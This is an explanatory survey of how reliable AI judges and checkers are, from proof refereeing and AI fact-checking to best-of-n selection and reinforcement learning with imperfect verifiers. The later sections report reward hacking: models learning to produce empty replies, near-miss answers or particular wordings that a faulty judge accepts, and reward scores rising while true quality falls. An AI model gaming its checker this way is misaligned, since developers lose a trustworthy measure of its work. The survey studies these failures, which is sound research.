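A mathematics journal usually asks only one person to review a paper, and mathematicians have no agreed standard for how closely that person should check it. Editors at top journals first ask senior experts for a quick opinion on whether the result is important, and send only the papers that pass to a referee for a full check (Greiffenhagen, 2023). Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, adds that mathematicians know the published literature contains many mistakes. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove point out that mathematicians rely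 on published results without checking the proofs in detail, so later readers don't necessarily catch these mistakes.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) collects cases that show both the strengths and the limits of refereeing. In 1993, questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. But this was the most famous result in decades, and the best experts were reading it. Vladimir Voevodsky, another leading mathematician, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. Nobody had noticed, because people rarely check the technical arguments of an author they trust. After years of work, the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, were only "99% certain" that it was correct.

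These accounts don't give an error rate, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would miss more errors than a typical referee. The closest measurement covers only AI systems, and research papers in general. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in papers. The best single model, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the general-purpose models together found 91. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a test built from corrections that mathematicians made to their own preprints.

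Referees also use knowledge that a grader's prompt usually leaves out. Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. The reviewer didn't look for an error and suggested formalising the argument in Lean. They explained that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a hidden error. The formalisation exposed a step that the manuscript had not proved.

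The reviewer was reasoning from the base rate, which also limits how reliable an AI grader's approval can be. If 1% of the claimed proofs of a famous problem were correct, and a grader had the error rates that the Ramanujan Challenge models had without the pipeline, only about one in seventeen of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

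## Can AI models tell whether a claim about the world is true?

Unlike a proof, which contains most of what a reader needs to check it, a claim about the world has to be compared with outside evidence. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced an early judge for such claims. The paper's test has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck. An answer passes if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as true.

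Marking the answers by hand was expensive, so Lin and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to do it. They trained it on about 6,900 true and false reference answers that they had written and about 15,500 answers from language models that they had labelled. To estimate how accurate GPT-judge would be on a new kind of model, they left one family of models out of the training data and tested it on that family's answers. They report 90–96% accuracy, which matches their results for the largest model in each family. Accuracy fell as low as 80% on smaller models and with other prompts, and the lowest result was on longer answers.

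GPT-judge also graded a person's answers and was right about 89.5% of them. But 94% of those answers were true, so a program that accepted every answer would have done better. GPT-judge must have wrongly rejected at least 4.5% of the person's answers. One of these said that the ugly duckling becomes a swan in Hans Christian Andersen's tale.

GPT-judge never marked answers to new questions either. Lin and colleagues put all 817 questions into its training data because they only wanted it to mark this test, so it may have learnt the answer key without learning much about how to recognise true claims. Others kept using the method for a while, and *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes training a new GPT-judge on the published data. General models with grading instructions have since replaced most judges of this kind. Researchers turned to systems that look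 up evidence to check claims that no answer key covers.

### Checking a long text claim by claim

Chatbots often write several paragraphs with dozens of claims, some true and some false. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual way to check them. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Wout Weghorst came on as a substitute against Argentina in 2022 and scored twice, the finest performance of the tournament."

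1. A language model splits the text into single claims: that Weghorst came on as a substitute in that match, and that he scored twice in it. The rest is an opinion, which the model should leave out.
2. A program searches Wikipedia or the web for each claim and collects short passages.
3. A language model reads the passages and labels each claim "supported" or "not supported".
4. A program adds up the labels, often by calculating the share of claims that are supported.

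Min, Krishna and colleagues made this approach popular with *FActScore* (2023). People split biographies written by language models into short facts and checked each one against Wikipedia, which supported only 58% of ChatGPT's facts. Scores from an automated version came within 2 percentage points of the human scores. As with the proof graders, though, the average score can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong.

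A Google DeepMind team led by Jerry Wei then built SAFE (2024), which uses Google searches instead of Wikipedia alone. On about 16,000 facts from the FActScore data, SAFE gave the same label as the human raters 72% of the time. The team investigated 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 and with the raters in 19. If those 100 were typical, SAFE disagreed with the raters and was wrong on about 7% of all the facts. It will also have made some of the same errors as the raters, which this check could not detect. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the raters, who could use only Wikipedia, and the team that judged the disagreements had also built SAFE. Still, these two problems probably don't account for all of SAFE's 76 to 19 lead, which shows that hurried human labels can be a poor ground truth.

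Later systems try to fix particular steps. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and FaStFact collects longer passages from documents because search snippets often contain too little information. VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and label all the claims in roughly one pass, which is much faster.

*EAVer* (2026) gives the whole job to one AI agent. The agent rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low, and groups the claims by the person or thing they are about. It searches only if a group contains a claim rated medium or low. This saves a lot of searching, but a model that is confident in a popular misconception may never look it up.

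Errors can enter at every step. If the splitter writes "He scored twice" without naming the match, the search may find a different match, and the label will be wrong even if it fits the evidence found. A search can also miss the relevant page or return one that repeats the falsehood. Tommaso Canetta, an Italian fact-checker, told DW that Russian propaganda has polluted the material that chatbots draw on. Good evidence doesn't guarantee a correct label either, since *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models' performance varied with how the researchers presented the evidence.

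A "supported" label means that the passages back the claim, so it is only as reliable as the passages. In EAVer, "unsupported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it fails to confirm, so an obscure true claim can get the same label as a false one.

Scoring a text by the share of its claims that are correct treats every claim as equally important. A page of medical advice with 19 correct statements and one dangerously wrong dose scores 95%. A model can also raise its score by padding the text with obvious truths. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) foresaw both problems and suggested giving severe falsehoods much more weight.

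### Chatbots as public fact-checkers

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of AI models' verdicts with those of professionals. The study tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". It measured performance with macro F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each label and averages the results. A perfect score is 1. Standard models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning hardly helped, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were on the web.

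DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database, and GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model often needed only to find the right summary and copy the verdict. The higher score is therefore good evidence that models can use existing fact checks, but almost no evidence that they can check claims themselves.

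The low scores also need careful interpretation. A model gets no credit for rating a claim "Half true" when PolitiFact rated it "Mostly true", though two sensible people could easily differ on that. An older study that DeVerna and colleagues cite found that even GPT-3 matched PolitiFact almost 70% of the time when the only labels were true and false. All 15 models date from early 2025 or earlier.

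People already use chatbots to check claims. On X, users can reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, "is this true?" In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool on X, between February and September 2025. The two tools gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. For 13.6%, one tool rated the post true and the other rated it false.

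Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a later version of the study, with 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers, in which the gap had almost disappeared. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Comparing Grok with individual fact-checkers is the fair way to do it, but the professionals disagreed on many of these posts, so matching their rate of agreement is a modest achievement.

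Wack and Warren collected a newer sample of 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. They excluded replies and posts that had been deleted, and used Claude to classify Grok's answers. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 posts, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". Nobody established which of the posts were in fact true, so this figure doesn't measure Grok's accuracy. Perplexity checked the claims behind a subset of the verdicts. Where it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, so at least one of the two was probably wrong in nearly a fifth of cases. Both may also have been wrong in some cases where they agreed, since models often make the same errors.

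Grok is much faster than Community Notes, X's other system, which lets volunteers write corrections that appear under a post if enough other users find them helpful. Grok typically answered within a minute, while the typical note appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. Only 3.3% of the posts in the sample had a visible note when Wack and Warren collected the data. But Grok's answers were often hard to check. Only 30% named a source or included a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% offered no evidence.

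### Breaking news

A chatbot that relies on existing fact checks should do worst on claims that nobody has fact-checked yet. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this in 2026. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Google's Gemini about claims just before and again after publishing their own articles on those claims.

In five months Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before it had published its fact check. Some errors were shared by several chatbots. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane. By a count of Full Fact's list, 27 of the 33 concerned pictures or videos, such as a fire in Glasgow that Grok and ChatGPT placed in Tel Aviv. Chatbots often corrected themselves after the fact check was published. All those that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture did so, but two Gemini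 models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission.

Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Google objected that the test used old models through a channel for developers, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. This matters because a model that cannot open a picture can do little more than guess, but the models still should not have answered confidently.

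Evidence from wars is similarly mixed. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts from Grok in the first days of that war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that Grok missed some manipulated material from the 2026 war but got other cases right, sometimes by citing professional fact-checkers such as the Persian-language site Factnameh.

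Other tests of how often chatbots spread falsehoods have produced different results. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. But Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that in a 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard of propaganda from China, Iran and Russia, chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than search engines. The two tests used different questions, so their results don't measure a trend, but the later result is a reason not to treat 35% as the current rate.

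Standard tests of automated fact-checking can hide the problem with new claims because they let models use evidence published after the claim was made. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, worked out when the evidence in one such test was published. A model was right 78.2% of the time when given only evidence known to predate the claim, and 84.4% of the time when given all the evidence. They attribute about half of that gain to hindsight and the rest to having more evidence to read. They found almost no difference on a second test, but that test contained little later evidence.

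A model may also remember from its training how a story ended. To test for this, Lu and Setiawan removed the names from claims. With no evidence to read, Qwen3-14B recognised 42% of the true claims when the names were included and 13% when they were removed. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because most claims in the test are false and it rejected more claims of both kinds. The drop in recognised true claims is consistent with the model relying on memory, but removing names also leaves claims like "[country] has developed a new vaccine", which nobody could check. *LiveFact* (2026) avoids the difficulty by adding new events every month and limiting the evidence by date.

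Better chatbots could also reduce the supply of human fact checks they depend on. In a working paper reported by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that fewer people wrote, rated and requested Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from the earlier trend. Three months is a short period for a trend, and the programme may have been declining for other reasons.

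### What a verdict of "true" can mean

Evans and colleagues call a question settled if almost everyone who investigates it thoroughly reaches the same answer, whether that takes a few minutes or years of training. One example is whether coughing stops a heart attack, which it does not. A judge's verdict on a settled question can be right or wrong in the ordinary sense. But the answer can still depend on time and place. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes asking chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but several models gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, or presented old information as current.

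When a question is still open, a judge can only assess the evidence so far. Facebook used to remove posts claiming that Covid-19 had been made in a laboratory, and stopped in May 2021 when the idea began to attract serious attention. Its mistake was to treat the question as settled, whatever the virus's origin turns out to be. Evans and colleagues would let an AI system take a side on open questions, such as how common life is in the universe or whether minimum wages reduce employment, provided that it made clear how uncertain the answer was. A judge that can only return "true" or "false" cannot express that uncertainty.

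Whether the minimum wage is too low depends partly on how much someone values higher pay for some workers against possible job losses for others. A judge can check the facts each side relies on, but calling the conclusion "true" would only reflect the values of the judge or of whoever wrote its instructions.

A post can be accurate and still mislead. Wack and Warren looked at posts that Grok had judged true but that carried a visible Community Note, and found that 37% of the notes didn't dispute the main claim. Those notes added context, objected to the framing or corrected a detail. In-between verdicts are also hard to interpret. Two people who each classified 100 of Grok's answers almost always agreed when both saw a clear true or false, but their agreement fell to 84% when they could also choose "mixed" or "declined".

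### A public body to assess AI statements

In 2021, Evans and colleagues proposed holding AI systems to higher standards of truthfulness than people. They distinguish truthfulness, which means stating only what is true, from honesty, which means stating only what one believes. They chose truthfulness because an institution can check a statement without finding out what the AI system believes. An honesty rule would also reward developers for building systems that believe convenient falsehoods.

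No system can always be right, so the proposed rule forbids only "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on complaints afterwards. Governments or the industry could run either kind of body.

Suppose an AI sales assistant claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one kind. An adjudicator would first have to establish that the claim is false, and then decide whether other AI systems would have avoided the error. Human evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems could each score the claim for accuracy. If both scores fell below a threshold, the claim would count as negligent.

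The number of statements would be enormous. Evans and colleagues point out that if a system states one negligent falsehood per thousand inputs, a tester needs several thousand inputs to estimate the rate. They therefore suggest using cheap software to predict what a full investigation would conclude in most cases, and keeping panels of experts or juries for a few. In practice the body would depend on automated judges, which make the kinds of error this section has described.

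The main objection is that such a body could do more harm than the falsehoods it was meant to prevent. A government or company could capture it and use it for censorship or propaganda. Even with good intentions, it could make today's mistakes official and harder to correct. Evans and colleagues raise this objection themselves and take it seriously, since every mechanism for deciding what is true will make errors.

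They reply that the body would punish only egregious falsehoods and leave human speech alone. An AI system could state that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Adjudicators would publish their reasoning, hear evidence from the developer, and keep reviewing old rulings without treating them as binding precedents. They could reverse a penalty if the punished statement turned out to be true.

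These rules guard fairly well against entrenching mistakes. They would have let an AI system discuss the laboratory theory in 2020, with caveats. They guard less well against capture, because whoever controls the institution also decides which questions count as settled and which falsehoods are egregious. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that questions that involve powerful interests are especially hard to protect, and they leave the institution's design largely open.

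Grok's history suggests how an owner might influence a model's answers. In 2025, its developer xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" after Grok posted unprompted about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted. Arab News reports that Musk also publicly attacked Grok's sourcing when it cited Media Matters, an organisation he has sued. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP she was concerned about Grok "receiving instructions to provide pre-authorized answers", The Sun Malaysia reported. None of this proves that Musk changed a particular verdict, but users could not easily tell if he had.

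Community Notes spreads this power among more people. The Columbia Journalism Review explains that a note appears only if users who have disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful. AI systems now write some of the notes, but these must pass the same vote. As a result, most notes never appear. The platform's owner still sets the rules. X's software never displays a note confirming that a post is accurate, and Wack and Warren found 2,981 of these hidden notes on the posts in their sample.

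The proposal also needs evaluators who understand a subject at least as well as the AI systems they assess. In 2021, Evans and colleagues wrote that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question. But by 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved physics problems that the specialists who wrote them had got wrong. If the benchmark systems had made the same mistake as the specialists, Astra's confident, correct answers would have counted as negligent falsehoods under the two-score test. The main protection would be the right to present evidence, which would probably have worked in the physics case because the specialists could find their errors once they looked again.

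## What happens when answers are selected or trained to satisfy the judge?

Researchers usually measure a judge's error rates on answers that no judge has filtered, but developers often use the judge as the filter. They have a model attempt a question many times and keep an answer the judge accepts, or they train the model to give more answers of the kind the judge accepts. Both methods favour correct answers, but also wrong answers that the judge fails to catch.

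Suppose a system answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The system keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. On each attempt, there is a 9% chance (0.10 × 0.90) that the judge accepts a correct answer and a 4.5% chance (0.90 × 0.05) that it accepts a wrong one. Correct answers get through twice as often as wrong ones, so the first accepted answer is correct 67% of the time. If the system is right only 1% of the time, those chances become 0.9% and 4.95%, and the first accepted answer is correct 15% of the time.

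More attempts do not raise these figures. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most N attempts:

chance of a correct final answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is correct and the judge accepts it, and s is the chance that the judge accepts an attempt, correct or not. The fraction a / s is the judge's precision, and the rest of the formula is the chance that it accepts at least one attempt. The table applies the formula to both systems. In the remaining cases, the judge accepts nothing.

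| Attempts | System right 10% of the time: correct final answer | Wrong final answer | System right 1% of the time: correct final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 34% | 17% | 4% | 22% |
| 20 | 63% | 32% | 11% | 59% |
| 100 | 67% | 33% | 15% | 84% |

With 100 attempts, the weaker system gives a wrong answer 84% of the time, even though its judge catches 95% of ordinary wrong answers. The judge has already accepted every wrong answer in the table, so running it on them again won't help if it gives the same verdicts.

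False acceptances matter much more than false rejections here. If the judge accepted every correct answer instead of 90% of them, the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise only from 67% to 69%. If it accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 5%, that share would rise to 91%. After a false rejection, the AI can usually try again, unless it is allowed only one attempt. Iyengar found that when an AI agent had one attempt at fixing each software bug, discarding fixes the judge scored below 0.5 cut the share of bugs solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

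### When attempts are not independent

The calculation unrealistically assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being correct and that the judge has a separate 5% chance of accepting each wrong answer. A system might be right 10% of the time because it always gets one question in ten right and never gets the others. With one attempt per question, 67% of its accepted answers are still correct. But with unlimited attempts, the judge eventually accepts a wrong answer to each of the remaining questions, so only 10% of accepted answers are correct.

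Real models are somewhere in between. Llama 3 8B solved each of 128 maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer to 96% of them. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, which is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

A judge also repeats its errors. If it always rejects a model's most common wrong answer, extra attempts do little harm. If it always accepts that answer, the search stops the first time the model gives it. Other judges may make the same mistake. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to maths questions and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

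Taking a majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong maths answers that were accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, but barely changed how often the final answer was correct. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method reduced false acceptances and raised the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points. With many attempts, a majority vote helps only if it raises the ratio of accepted correct answers to accepted wrong ones.

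### Can a weak model catch up by trying again?

Some researchers hoped that a cheap model could match an expensive one given enough attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on short programming tasks, using each task's standard tests as the judge. A program counted as wrongly accepted if it passed these tests but failed a much larger set. For example, one program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

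Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the standard tests. For several models, this share was so large that they could not match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. The share also grew with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks early and then kept trying on the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues calculated when to stop if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. For all four models in that analysis, the best limit was five attempts or fewer, even if computing cost nothing.

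The larger test sets are not perfect either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automated checkers, cites an inspection of programs from one of the two benchmarks, which found that only about half of those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong. The weak models' disadvantage may therefore be smaller than it looked, although any judge that accepts some wrong answers still limits how accurate the selected answers can be.

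Iyengar later found that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass the tests. On one benchmark, the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This fits with the earlier result, because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. But the 1.5% error rate measured on Vicuna-7B would be a serious underestimate for GPT-4o.

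### When the score rises and quality falls

Some judges return a score, and the developer keeps the answer that scores highest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this affects quality, using reward models trained to predict which answers people prefer. Human labels were too expensive, so a large reward model supplied the "true" scores in place of people, and smaller reward models were trained on its preferences. The researchers then selected answers that a smaller model scored highly, or trained a language model to produce them, and scored the results with the large model.

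The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell. For choosing the best of n answers, they fitted this formula:

true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model normally produces. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the judge. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, followed a similar curve, with βd replaced by β log d.

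A high score comes partly from a good answer and partly from an error in its favour. Picking the highest score selects for both, so quality would rise more slowly than the score. But Gao and colleagues show that simple random errors of this kind could not make quality fall. One likely cause of the fall is that selection favours unusual answers, on which the judge's errors are larger.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in training methods that use no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original 2022 study gave no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. The 2022 and 2024 experiments both used a model's preferences as the standard of quality, so they don't show where the curve would peak for a judge of correctness.

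### How much error can training tolerate?

Many developers now train models on questions with reference answers or tests. The model answers each question several times, and a checker gives each answer a 1 or a 0. In a common method called GRPO, the training program compares each mark with the average for that question and makes the above-average answers more likely. If every answer gets the same mark, the model learns nothing from the question.

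Suppose the checker's errors are random. With the judge from the first example, a correct answer scores 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.05, so correct answers have an advantage of 0.85. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the sign of this difference determines the outcome of training. The model improves if the difference is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. In this theory, errors that leave the difference positive slow training but don't lower the accuracy the model eventually reaches. In experiments with a small model on Python tasks, training changed direction at zero, as predicted.

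Real training has a limited budget, so a delay can still lower the final result. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on Python problems. They grouped the model's answers by question and reversed the test results for randomly chosen groups. With correct results, the model scored 0.890 on new problems. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, but at 40% the score dropped substantially. These estimates are rough, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss as large as 2.9 points.

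Reversing a whole group does fairly little damage, because four correct groups easily outweigh one reversed group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for 10% of whole groups, the model's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891. Reversing the results for 10% of individual answers instead did more damage, and the best score fell to 0.864.

They also replaced the tests with language-model judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's marks kept rising. They ran the experiment only once with each judge, but this looks like the pattern Gao and colleagues found.

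Nobody has established a safe error rate that applies to all models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a Qwen model still learned well with 40% of questions mismarked, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so some of the apparent tolerance for bad judges may be specific to Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a maths benchmark when its rewards were random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct. Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but one explanation is that Qwen had already seen many of the benchmark's questions.

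### Rules and models as checkers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared rule-based and model-based checkers for maths. More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set of questions. The rules also wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved problems whose answers were harder to match.

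The researchers then had a small language model review every answer that the rules rejected. Training with both checks raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 but took 25.7% longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker matters more when answers are harder to verify.

Making the judge more accurate on ordinary answers did not make it safer to use in training. Huang and colleagues trained the small model to mark answers better, and on a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its sensitivity from 49% to 62%. But when they used it to train another model, the marks it gave surged after about 450 steps while the true quality of the answers fell. The model being trained reached a best benchmark average of 55.6, barely above the result with rules alone, and its accuracy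 later collapsed.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's judgments as the measure of true quality. Those judgments had closely matched people's on ordinary answers, but the researchers don't report a human check of them on answers from late in training. However, the fall in benchmark accuracy supports GPT-4o's judgments of those later answers.

Another judge did much better. It gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning first, and its marks stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of judge, although the evidence from training is a single run.

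*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the judge kept rewarding replies without content. To fix this, Zhao and colleagues retrained judges on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 replies that contained no solution and were labelled incorrect. The new judges accepted almost no empty replies in tests, and the smaller one agreed very well with people on ordinary answers (a kappa of 0.90). But Gupta and Joshi note that Zhao and colleagues tested the new judges only on fixed replies, so it is not clear how well they would work while a model was training against them.

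### Errors that a model can learn to produce

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a perfect checker to see which did the most harm. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result. The same was true of a fault that rejected correct answers in a common format, because the models learned to use another format. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, but one of the models, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese and its arithmetic still improved.

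Consistent false acceptances did more harm. One faulty checker accepted answers that were close to the right number. The models learned to give close answers, and after about 50 training steps the checker was accepting nearly everything. Almost every answer then got the same mark, so the models stopped improving.

Other checkers accepted any answer worded in a particular way. When that wording usually accompanied sound arithmetic, the model levelled off at 64% accuracy, compared with 86% with a perfect checker. When it accompanied a poor method, accuracy fell below 1%.

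The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted near misses to accept only those above the right answer, or only those below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models did worse, probably because the rewards pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

Using a perfect checker once every ten steps mostly prevented the models from levelling off early, but preventing a collapse required using it every other step. The models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. A perfect checker is available for sums, but developers mostly use judges for tasks where they have no such checker.

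False acceptances are therefore more dangerous than false rejections if a model can learn to produce them. The evidence for this difference is weaker when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Rad and colleagues with two checkers that gave correct answers the same average advantage over incorrect ones. The model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Plesner and colleagues also tried to compare the two kinds of error, but they couldn't separate the effects because their method reversed whole groups.

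Some false acceptances do little harm. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete programming tests inflated the rewards during training by about 8 points, but the model did no worse on new problems. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps, so the model had apparently not learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. False rejections can also lower a model's performance. Correcting them in a maths checker raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

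An initially reliable judge may become less reliable as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free judge whose specificity fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger. That test involved no training, but it suggests that developers should not rely on error rates measured before training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking true quality with a separate checker that isn't used for rewards.

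## Can a judge's errors be corrected?

Anyone who knows how often a judge makes each kind of error can correct the scores it reports without knowing which verdicts were wrong. Correcting individual verdicts requires other judges or people.

### Working back to the true score

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, and a system gets 40 out of 100 questions right. The judge accepts 36 of the 40 correct answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so it reports a score of 54%. In general:

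reported score = true score × sensitivity + (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity)

For a system that is right 90% of the time, the same judge gives a score of 84%. The weak system's score is too high because the judge accepts some of its many wrong answers, and the strong system's score is too low because the judge rejects some of its many correct answers. The two kinds of error cancel out only when the true score is 75%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with these error rates as its main example.

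Solving the equation for the true score gives the correction:

true score = (reported score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the weak system, this is (0.54 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.60, or 40%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

In practice, developers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked. Any error in these estimates carries over into the corrected score, and dividing by 0.60 makes it larger. If the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and there are so many machine verdicts that they add almost no uncertainty, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% ± 10 points. Halving the interval's width would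 take about 800 human-marked answers instead of 200.

Lee and colleagues mention a case in which about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide. The reported score there is 30%, which for this judge means that none of the answers are correct, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. For most scores, 200 labels give a much rougher estimate.

The mix of correct and wrong answers also affects the width of the interval. For this judge, specificity is harder to estimate precisely than sensitivity, so using 120 wrong and 80 correct answers narrows the interval to about ±9 points. Since nobody knows which answers are correct before marking them, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten correct and ten wrong answers.

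They also tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, they estimated how often users preferred each of six early chatbots, including GPT-4. The correction removed most of the bias for all six. The intervals contained the true figure at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

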